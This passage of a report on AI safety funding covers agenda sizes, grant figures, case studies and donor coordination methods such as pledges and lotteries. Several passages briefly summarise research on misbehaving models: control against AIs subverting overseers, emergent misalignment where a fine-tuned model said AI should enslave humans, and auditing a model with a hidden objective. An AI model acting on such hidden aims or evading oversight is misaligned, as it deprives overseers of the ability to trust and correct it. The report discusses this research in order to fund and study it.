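A proper test would therefore start from agendas rather than people. Someone would have to list comparable agendas in advance, define success for each, and record all the effort that went into them, including salaries and equipment that other institutions paid for. A list drawn up afterwards would leave out agendas that were abandoned early. The funder would also have to deliberately give some agendas less than the supposed threshold, choosing them by lottery so that the most promising didn't all end up with the large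 grants.

The S-shaped agenda gives an idea of how large an experiment would have to be. With 400 units, a funder could give 10 units to each of 20 agendas and 5 units to each of another 40. If the curve is S-shaped, the funder can expect 11 successes from the large grants and 4 from the small ones. If returns are constant and 5 units still give a 10% chance, it can expect 4 from each group, and the large grants would lead by 7 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. The experiment could therefore distinguish S-shaped from constant returns, but it would need 60 comparable agendas and enough years for them to succeed or fail. It would also be hard to ask 40 teams to work with grants that the funder suspects are too small.

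AI research agents like those in Chen and colleagues' trial might make a small version affordable. Researchers could have one agent, then two, five and ten, work on the same flaw in a language model, repeat each run many times from the same starting point, and plot the result against effort on a linear axis. The results would apply only to problems that already have a trustworthy benchmark. On a new research agenda, much of the early effort that seems to yield nothing may go into working out what to measure.

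## How AI safety funding is spread and what scale projects have needed

Nobody has run an experiment like that on AI safety agendas. The available evidence is a rough count of the people working on each agenda, incomplete funding figures, and the histories of a few agendas that grew, stalled or lost their backers.

### The people on each agenda

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes about 70 agendas and estimates the full-time staff of 63 of them. Most of the estimates are wide ranges, such as 5 to 50 people for control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. The table sorts the 63 agendas by the upper end of each estimate.

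| Upper estimate of staff | Number of agendas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 18 | Theories of how AI systems form concepts; tests for messages hidden in a model's output |
| 11 to 20 | 8 | Using weak models to supervise stronger ones; tests of whether a model can copy itself |
| 21 to 50 | 19 | Control; removing dangerous knowledge from models |
| 51 to 100 | 13 | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; tests for deception |
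| More than 100 | 5 | Reverse engineering of networks; capability evaluations |

The lower estimates add up to about 1,140 people and the upper ones to about 2,870. Both totals include some people more than once, because a researcher can work on several agendas. They also exclude more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, who work on what the compilers call "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own output.

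Counting by employer gives a smaller field. In 2025, nearly 70 organisations, university groups and company teams had about 620 people doing technical AI safety work, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so people did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count leaves out academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety, and its figure for one university centre was ten people when the centre had about 18. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

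Dividing 620 people by 70 agendas gives about nine per agenda, while the compilers' ranges give an average of 18 to 46. The true average depends mostly on how much double counting there is. People on the same agenda also rarely work in the same place. The median employer in the 2025 count had five technical safety staff, the low end of the usual estimate for the smallest viable research group, and about two in five employers had fewer.

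People are also more concentrated in a few agendas than the averages suggest. On the lower estimates, seven agendas have at least 50 people each and account for about half the total, while the 18 smallest account for about 4%. If funders closed all 18 and could retrain everyone without loss, they would free at most about 160 people, fewer than may already work on reverse engineering alone. The example of thirty units split evenly among ten agendas therefore doesn't describe the field well. Finishing one agenda by closing others would require closing some of the bigger ones.

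The compilers list each agenda's main publications for the year, which gives a crude measure of returns. The 18 smallest agendas have 127 publications in total, or at least 0.8 per person. The five largest have 138, or at most 0.3 per person. This comparison is biased towards the small agendas, because the compilers probably leave out more of what a crowded field publishes, company teams keep some work private, and a blog post counts as much as a year-long experiment. The result is consistent with the studies of university grants and, like them, doesn't measure progress towards a solution.

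### How funders divide the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running digest of what the main charitable funders give. Manifund is itself a small funder that lets donors and independent grantmakers back projects publicly. The table shows the funders for which the bulletin gives both the total amount and the number of grants in 2025. The averages were calculated for this report.

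| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | 88 | $390,000 | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $42,000 | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $60,000 | $4 million |

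Including the other funders in the digest, the total is about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 figure. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others, and both include policy work and training programmes as well as research. The expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving is for catastrophic risks in general.

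The forecasts are also shaky. An edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from a few months earlier gave an expected figure of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. That figure was double the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website. The later edition lowered it to $200 million, based on what Longview had said it aimed to move. The expected figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million.

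Calls for technical research have mostly spread money widely. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving offered $40 million across 21 research areas, or $1.9 million per area if divided evenly. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that Manifund puts at over £27 million. In February 2026 the institute announced awards to 60 projects, so the average award was at most £450,000. The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

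The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, moved towards bigger grants in 2026. Its public database shows 88 grants so far this year, averaging $3.3 million, nearly twice the 2025 average. Manifund lists three large grants that the database omits: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for work on control, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million, with 44% of it in the two biggest grants.

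Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and up to $200 million or more for organisations ready to grow. This is close to Nelson's advice for aircraft, which was to try several approaches while they are cheap and keep the large sums for those that look good.

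In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants.

Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to TNW, a technology news site. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. Most of that may go to other causes, and the amount depends on the share prices of AI companies, but 2% of it would exceed everything the funders in Manifund's digest gave in 2025. The Counterfactual, a blog, argues that using such sums well would take more than scaling up today's fellowships and research organisations.

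Expected funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the number of technical staff has been growing by about a fifth a year. If the forecasts are roughly right, agendas that remain small in 2027 will more often lack experienced people than money.

### Effort per agenda

Nobody publishes AI safety spending by research agenda. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to show funders how much each agenda had already received, but this proved hard. The 2025 edition no longer collates funding figures.

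Two rough calculations suggest that an average agenda outside the AI companies gets something like $2 million to $5 million a year, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2025. If half of that paid for research, it comes to $2.5 million for each of 70 agendas. Nine people at $250,000 each, including overheads, cost $2.3 million. The AI companies' own spending would raise the average, perhaps a great deal, but they don't report it. The 2025 catalogue puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

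Whether $2 million to $5 million is enough depends on the agenda. The histories of AI safety agendas are a better guide than projects in other fields, which have varied widely in scale. The Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers at some 20 main centres and the Apollo programme about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out universal gravitation more or less alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

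Interpretability is the AI safety agenda that most resembles a large scientific programme. It is difficult partly because a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept, such as a city or a type of coding error.

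Sparse autoencoders didn't need a large team to show promise. In autumn 2023, two groups published similar results within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came from a handful of researchers using small public models. A far larger team at Anthropic wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), but they also began with a toy one-layer model, breaking its 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features.

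Applying the method to leading models took much more. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Outsiders could not have done either with any amount of money, because the companies don't give them access to the inner workings of those models.

Google DeepMind then covered a large fixed cost for other researchers by releasing more than 400 autoencoders for a family of open models, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Training them took over 20% of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and about 20 pebibytes of storage. If a modern chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that much computing costs about $110,000. At two cents per gigabyte, storing the data costs about $450,000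 a month. These sums are far beyond a $42,000 grant, but an average agenda could afford them, and a student with one chip can then use the results.

Returns to scale were smooth when measured by how faithfully an autoencoder reproduces the model's activity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which reports the GPT-4 work, found that errors fall along a regular curve as the autoencoder grows, with each further improvement requiring a larger increase in size than the last. But the autoencoder still missed a great deal. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's version, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing.

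In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful requests from users. The team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activity. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not met in training, and the autoencoder detectors did worse. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results after tests on 113 datasets.

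Larger autoencoders have little room to improve on linear probes at detecting harmful requests, because the probes are cheaper and already score close to perfect. For other uses, there is a stronger argument that today's autoencoders are too small and that their usefulness will jump once they capture most of what a model does. Autoencoders can reveal things researchers had not thought of, while linear probes find only what researchers already know to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, with autoencoders among their tools. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed.

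At the end of 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and recommended "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies light tools to concrete problems. The catalogue estimates that 30 to 60 people already work this way, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. Google DeepMind kept the older tools as well, and in December 2025 it released a second, larger set of autoencoders that other researchers can use without paying for the training.

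The pragmatic turn changes the returns curve as well as the method. A complete account of a network's workings might be worth little until it is nearly finished, since whatever remains unexplained could be the dangerous part, but a probe that catches one kind of misbehaviour is useful on its own. Researchers who switch to probes may be giving up a larger benefit, but their work can be useful without the whole field working on the same problem.

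### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 a small team made an important finding with very little money. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure computer code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so what the model learned seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

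The paper has eight authors, several of them at Truthful AI, a nonprofit with only a few staff. At OpenAI's list price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words), one training run would have cost about $45 if the examples averaged 300 tokens each. The researchers' time cost far more, coming to $400,000 if all eight spent three months on the project at $200,000 a year each.

Other researchers quickly built on this result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder and identified a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made a model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model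 behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to undo the misalignment.

Inoculation prompting, a remedy that involves asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training, grew partly out of research on emergent misalignment. By November 2025, Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train its own models. The catalogue lists 17 publications on emergent misalignment, a staff of 10 to 50, and more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving. The agenda went from a surprising result to a method in commercial use in about nine months, and no single funder had to get it past a threshold.

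The average cost of such a discovery is higher than $400,000, because that figure leaves out small projects that looked for something equally surprising and found nothing. Nobody keeps a list of those projects, but if one in twenty succeeds, an important finding costs $8 million on average, which is more than an average agenda gets in a year. This still favours many small projects, because a single team with $8 million would try fewer ideas.

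The low cost also depended on other people's spending. OpenAI had paid to develop GPT-4o and sold access to it cheaply, just as universities pay for the laboratories of professors who do well on small grants. The expensive autoencoder research, which had been disappointing as a way to detect harmful requests, later helped explain a result it had played no part in finding. A funder who had ended that research after March 2025 would have saved money but made it harder for researchers to explain the result that June.

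### Superalignment at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the field's most ambitious concentrated effort so far. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it using large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

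The wording mattered because a fifth of the 2023 total is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing doubled each year, that amount would be a tenth of the company's total in 2024 and just over 1% by 2027. A fixed amount can still be enough for a research agenda with a threshold, as long as OpenAI delivers it.

OpenAI apparently did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

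The team did publish research in that time. Its best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, labelled the training examples for GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. The team also developed the autoencoder for GPT-4, though OpenAI published it after the team had disbanded.

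Superalignment's collapse was an institutional failure, although it is sometimes cited as a failure of concentrated research. The idea of an automated alignment researcher never received the promised effort, so the collapse is not evidence about whether 20% would have been enough. Work on the idea has continued at Anthropic, where Leike now leads a team and a 2026 trial tested a modest version of the same plan by having agents work on ten known failings of language models. Weak-to-strong research, however, has shrunk to an estimated 2 to 20 people, and the catalogue lists no named successor to the team at OpenAI.

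The case does show that concentration carries a risk the returns curves leave out, because one employer can end the whole effort. Suppose an organisation has a 15% chance each year of closing or changing course. It then has a 52% chance of supporting a four-year agenda to the end. If three such organisations each do a third of the work and their fortunes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one lasts and a 53% chance that at least two do. So if the agenda can succeed with a third of the planned effort, dividing it among three organisations is much safer. If it needs two-thirds, dividing it makes almost no difference, and if it needs all of the effort, dividing it is clearly worse, since the chance that all three last is only 14%.

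A funder can therefore concentrate on one agenda while spreading money across several organisations, as the geneticists did, if the organisations share their results and the agenda can absorb some losses and still reach the threshold. Superalignment had neither safeguard. Its computing came from a single company that had profitable uses for every chip, and no outside funder could have made up the shortfall.

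### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a more open bet with public money. Its Safeguarded AI programme, under David Dalrymple, had a budget of £59 million for a version of the approach called guaranteed-safe AI in the catalogue. In this approach, people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify precisely what counts as safe. An AI system then proposes an action with a proof that it meets this specification, and a "gatekeeper" lets through only actions whose proofs it can verify.

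This looks like a clear threshold, since a guarantee needs both an accurate model of the world and a system that can produce the proofs. ARIA therefore divided the programme among three groups of teams, one for the mathematical languages and tools, one for the machine learning, and one for trying the method in real industries. It planned to give £18 million, or 31% of the budget, to a single organisation for the machine learning.

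The programme continued, but ARIA seems to have dropped that award in late 2025 and shifted the focus towards the mathematical tools. General-purpose AI models had become much better at writing code and formal proofs, so there was less reason to pay a dedicated organisation to build a specialised system. If this account is right, ARIA dropped the award because other people's spending had lowered the cost of the part that had seemed to need the most concentrated funding, not because the idea or the institution had failed.

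The same thing could happen to other agendas. AI companies spend far more on general ability than anyone spends on safety, so a threshold that consists mainly of writing code or proofs may fall by itself within a year or two. One that consists of working out what "safe" means in a power grid or a hospital probably won't, because that depends on knowledge that engineers and doctors have but nobody has written down. A funder who believes an agenda is below its threshold should fund the parts that aren't getting cheaper on their own.

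Critics doubt that guaranteed-safe AI can work outside narrow settings, because they think nobody can model a world with people in it well enough. ARIA's work so far has not settled the question. The catalogue puts the number of people working on the agenda at 10 to 100 and lists only five publications for the year. So few publications could mean that the agenda has not yet reached its threshold or that it never will.

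### Which agendas look short of a threshold

An agenda's size alone is weak evidence of whether it has passed a threshold. It is more informative to look at whether separate small teams regularly produce results that somebody uses, and whether there is a known cost that nobody has yet paid.

Capability evaluations, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests have almost certainly passed any threshold. Each has at least 100 people working on it, AI companies use the results, and a new team can contribute within months. Research on emergent misalignment has almost certainly passed it too, although the field is much smaller. Work on sparse autoencoders no longer needs a large sponsor to get going, and the open question is how valuable the results are. Extra money will probably still do some good in all of these areas, but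 the argument for concentrating funding is not a reason to put it there.

The best candidates for a threshold still ahead are agendas that have to build something large and complete. Guaranteed-safe AI is one, at least when it aims at more than verified software, which is useful by itself. Another is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a plan for a powerful model that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The catalogue lists two publications and an estimated 1 to 10 people for it. If the plan needs a new kind of large model, training one will take more funding than ten researchers' salaries. The complete reverse engineering of a leading model may also belong here, but 100 to 200 people already work on it, and a funder would want a reason to expect 400 to succeed.

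The record doesn't show whether small theoretical agendas need more staff, more years, or an idea that neither would produce. About three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both people and AI systems. Between one and ten work on theories of how AI systems form concepts. These agendas cost so little that a funder can keep them going without settling the question. At $250,000 a person, the 18 smallest agendas together would cost at most about $40 million a year.

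Control research may soon provide better evidence than any of these. Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, which would pay for about 115 researchers at $300,000 each, including overheads and some computing. That is more than twice the upper estimate of how many people worked on control in 2025, though Redwood also does other work and is unlikely to hire that fast. Control was already producing usable methods with a few dozen people, so if its results grow only in line with its staff, or more slowly, a threshold was not holding it back. If researchers can soon do something with control that no small team could have done, such as convincing a sceptical developer that a system it distrusts is safe to use, that would be the first good example of a threshold in AI safety.

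## What one donor should do when others are also giving

Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research changes what other donors should do about control. If control research has a threshold, the grant has a good chance of taking it past that point, and another $100,000 from somebody else would then have diminishing returns. The rules for dividing a budget assume that one person decides where all the money goes. A donor who decides only a small part of it has to estimate where each agenda will be on its returns curve after everyone else has given.

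The table shows how many percentage points one donor adds to the chance that the S-shaped agenda from the earlier examples succeeds, depending on how much the others give.

| Others give | One donor adds 5 units | One donor adds 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 55 points |
| 5 | 45 points | 80 points |
| 10 | 35 points | 45 points |
| 15 | 10 points | 10 points |

As before, a lone funder with 10 units should put them all into one agenda. But if others have already put 5 units into each of two agendas, the funder should split the 10 units evenly between them, because two grants of 5 would add 90 points in total and one grant of 10 would add only 80.

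Donors can also each give to a single agenda and still, together, spread the field's money too thinly. Suppose thirty donors have 1 unit each, and each of ten agendas has a threshold of 10 units. If every donor gives the whole unit to an agenda picked at random, the chance that at least one agenda reaches its threshold is only about 0.5%.

### Small gifts to a project with a threshold

A small gift to a project with a threshold isn't necessarily wasted if nobody knows how much the other donors will give. Suppose a project needs $1 million and yields nothing with less, and the others are equally likely to give any total from $500,000 to $1.5 million. A $10,000 gift has a 1% chance of completing the project, since it does so only if the others give between $990,000 and $1 million. Paying for the whole project would make success certain but cost 100 times as much, so the small gift buys just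 as much success per dollar.

The two are equal because the range of the others' giving is $1 million wide, the same as the cost of the project. If the range were $900,000 to $1.1 million, the gift would have a 5% chance of completing the project and be worth five times as much. If the donor knows that the others will give only $200,000, the gift does nothing, like any other gift below $800,000.

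Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning in the case of buying factory-farmed chicken. Kagan (2011) asked how consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can object to buying one chicken when the butcher won't notice a single sale. He answered that butchers order chickens by the crate. If a crate holds 25, a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that makes another 25 birds suffer, so the expected harm of each purchase is one chicken's suffering. He added the proviso "absent any special information to the contrary".

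Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that people usually do have such information. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's arithmetic would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But sales never come near 18,000, so the true average is practically zero. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, it is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have slack like this at every stage, and that even a little is enough if people can count on it.

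For a donor, the answer to this dispute depends on how much anyone can know about the gap between the others' gifts and the threshold. Kagan imagined a light at the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. Shoppers don't have such a light, but a donor can ask an organisation how much it needs and how much it has raised. Budolfson's objection is strongest when the threshold is a known price, such as the cost of a training run. It is much weaker when an agenda might need anything from 1 to 100 units, because a gift then has some chance of being decisive wherever in that range the others' total falls.

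A small gift can be useless even when donors haven't failed to cooperate. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to the whole group. Suppose a project is $800,000 short and only ten donors with $10,000 each are interested. None of them should give, and it would be no better if all ten did, so they need a different project. If a hundred such donors are interested, they could complete the project together, but none of them has a reason to go first, so they need a way to coordinate.

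### Whether to favour neglected agendas

Many donors use a simpler guide, neglectedness, which favours problems that others ignore. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three numbers: the good that solving a problem would do, the share of it that doubling the effort would solve, and a measure of how few resources already go to it. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar does less. At the start of an S-shaped curve, each further dollar does more. In the table, 5 units add 45 points to an agenda that has already had 5 units, but only 10 points to one that has had none.

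Šimčikas, who argued that a cause can be too neglected, conceded to a reader that the formula remains true by definition, because its terms cancel out to good done per dollar. But he thought it failed for a completely new cause, where any amount of money is an infinite percentage increase. The reader suggested measuring neglect relative to the amount a donor is ready to invest, since a large investment might cover set-up costs that a small one would not.

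In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that a donor can't directly infer from past spending what the next dollar will do, because returns curves differ in scale and shape. For instance, $2 million might be plenty for a mathematical theory that three people are working on, but hardly a start on a new kind of large model. A comment on Šimčikas's essay quotes Oesterheld's guess that the first $10,000 in most cause areas probably goes to setting priorities, organising, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

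In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi argues that a community that assumes diminishing returns may overlook a project that pays off only after a large joint effort. Its members see no reason to save up, and no need to coordinate except to avoid crowding the same opportunity. Broi doesn't claim that such a project exists and accepts that when nobody knows where a threshold lies, expected returns may diminish anyway.

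Broi illustrates the risk with a game between two donors who both want the largest total benefit. The result is worth 2 if both back the joint project, 1 if both back an ordinary project with diminishing returns, and 0.6 if they choose differently. On these figures, a donor should back the joint project if there is more than a 22% chance that the other will too. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If a project needs ten donors and each of the other nine is 90% likely to join, there is only a 39% chance that all nine do.

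80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, but says that diminishing returns "are the norm" and are most likely logarithmic. It thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure because early work also provides information, and a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. Šimčikas agrees that the value of this information can outweigh the set-up costs, and calls his own point minor. 80,000 Hours also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. If well-informed donors with similar values have examined an agenda and passed it over, its lack of funding counts against it.

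This is a good reply for a problem as broad as AI safety, which contains many projects of varying difficulty. It is less convincing for an agenda with three researchers, which is more like a small organisation. 80,000 Hours itself thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations, and Ben Todd, one of its founders, has written that the fifth member of a charity's staff can easily have more impact than the fourth. The information is also useful only if somebody can act on it. A $10,000 pilot that shows an agenda is promising achieves little if nobody can provide the other $990,000.

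However, the pilot may help attract that money. Feng notes that a gift to an ignored field can draw other donors' attention to it. If a $10,000 gift makes others one percentage point more likely to complete a $1 million project, it has the same chance of being decisive as in the earlier example. This comparison slightly overstates the gift's value, because the others would probably have done some good with their money elsewhere.

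### Conditional pledges

The simplest remedy for scattered donors is to talk to each other. Broi points out that the game leaves this option out, and that a donor who cares only about results has every reason to talk to the others. A few phone calls may be enough to coordinate five foundations, but they are less useful for hundreds of individuals or for donors who disagree about which agenda is best.

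A donor can also save up alone. Someone who sets aside $200,000 a year can pay for a $1 million project after five years, if it is still worth doing by then, but someone who sets aside $10,000 a year would need 100 years.

A pledge that binds only if the total reaches a target protects donors from paying for an unfinished project. The organiser announces a sum and a deadline, donors pledge their shares, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach that sum in time, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In the $10,000 example, there is a 49% chance that the project falls short even with the gift. If the donor keeps the money in those cases, the expected cost of a 1% chance of completing the project drops from $10,000 to $5,100.

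The drawback of pledges is that, until the deadline, donors can't use the money elsewhere and the research team doesn't know whether it can hire anyone. Pledges can also fail in several ways.

- The target may be wrong. If an agenda needs $1.5 million and the organiser asks for $1 million, the campaign can succeed and the research still achieve nothing.
- One refusal can be fatal. If a project needs all ten of its possible donors and each is 90% likely to pledge, it has a 35% chance of reaching its target. With twelve possible donors the chance rises to 89%, but each then has only a 21% chance of being decisive, and may prefer to leave this project to the others.
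- Donors may treat each other's money as free. Suppose a $1 million project would do only as much good as $300,000 spent elsewhere. Nine donors have pledged $100,000 each, and the tenth thinks that another $100,000 will buy $300,000 worth of good. But if the tenth refuses, the other nine get their money back and can do good with it, so the real cost of going ahead is still $1 million.

Another risk is that nobody pledges. A refund removes most of the danger of pledging but doesn't reward it, so donors who expect the campaign to fail may not pledge, which causes it to fail. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target.

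Suppose a project needs $100,000 from each of ten donors, all of whom think it worth the money, and the bonus is $5,000. If the other nine pledge, the tenth donor's pledge completes the project, and if they don't, the tenth donor gets $5,000 for pledging. Pledging is better in both cases, which is why Tabarrok called the contract dominant. If all ten see this, they all pledge and the organiser pays no bonuses.

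Someone still has to guarantee the bonuses, which would come to $45,000 if nine donors pledged and one didn't. Tabarrok had in mind an entrepreneur who takes this risk in return for a profit when the project goes ahead. An entrepreneur who makes $20,000 on each success and loses $45,000 on each failure breaks even if about 69% of campaigns succeed. It would be hard to find anyone willing to make that bet on an untested research agenda.

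The bonus may also have little effect on altruists. A donor who cares only about the total good done gains nothing from the $5,000 if the organiser would otherwise have given it away just as well. And if there are more possible donors than the project needs, pledging is no longer always a donor's better choice, because the project may be funded without them.

### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives one donor enough money to act alone, so the donors don't have to agree on what to fund. For example, a hundred donors each put in $10,000, the organiser draws one name, and the winner decides where the whole $1 million goes. Each donor controls $10,000 on average. If a project needs $1 million and has no other support, giving it $10,000 achieves nothing, but entering the lottery gives a donor a 1% chance of paying for all of it.

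On the S-shaped curve, a donor who gives 5 units to an agenda with no other money adds 10 points to its chance of success. If three such donors hold a lottery, each has a one-third chance of directing 15 units, which would add 90 points, so entering is worth 30 points on average. The advantage disappears if others have already brought several agendas to 10 units. A donor can then add 35 points by giving 5 units to one of them, and a lottery winner can do no better than split the 15 units among three of them, which also averages 35 points per entrant.

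A lottery also saves time, whatever the shape of the returns. The winner can spend a month studying agendas, which none of the hundred donors could justify for a $10,000 donation. The essay *Small donors can still have a significant impact* recommends lotteries to people who give too little to make research worthwhile. It also passes on the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that if large donors do more good per dollar, small donors can match them by entering a lottery, because a small donation becomes a large one if they win.

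The obvious drawback is that 99 of the hundred donors have their money directed by a stranger, perhaps to an agenda they consider a dead end. On average a donor loses nothing by this, because the other 99 would have made their own choices anyway, but many people will dislike it. The field also gets one person's judgement when it might have had a hundred people's, which matters if some of the donors know promising researchers the winner doesn't know. A lottery also can't help if the threshold is far above the pot, as when the winner has $1 million and the agenda needs $50 million.

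### A lead funder

A lead funder that can pay the full amount needed to reach a threshold solves the coordination problem for everyone else. AI safety already has such a funder in Coefficient Giving. The essay on small donors considers a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had just received $11 million from that foundation. Either the centre ends up with $1,000 more, or the foundation gives it $1,000 less next time and spends that money elsewhere. In both cases the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 the foundation gave.

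The same reasoning applies to a project with a threshold if the lead funder intends to pay whatever is missing. Suppose an agenda needs 10 units and a small donor gives 1. The lead funder then gives 9 instead of 10 and has 1 left for its next best project. The small donor has in effect funded one unit of that project, so the threshold makes no difference to the value of the gift.

This argument fails if the lead funder has already turned down the agenda. According to the essay, large grantmakers have considered and rejected many of the organisations that say they have funding gaps. A donor who thinks the rejection was a mistake has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

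A lead funder can also offer part of the cost on the condition that others cover the rest, for example 8 of the 10 units if others give 2. Small donors then face a threshold of 2 units, which a few of them might reach. But if the lead funder would have paid all 10 anyway, the condition is misleading, because the small donors' 2 units only free the lead funder's money for something else. If the lead funder would in fact withhold its 8 units and the others offer only 1, the agenda gets nothing despite promises of 9 units.

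The main drawback of relying on a lead funder is that much depends on one organisation's judgement. If it backs a dead end or stops too early, nobody else may have enough money to correct the mistake, and small donors who top up its grants will have made the same mistake. The essay suggests that small donors can do more good as "angel" donors, who find people and projects that the large foundations have missed and could expand later. A first gift can be worthwhile even if it is far below an agenda's threshold, provided it pays for a test whose result could persuade a larger funder to take over.
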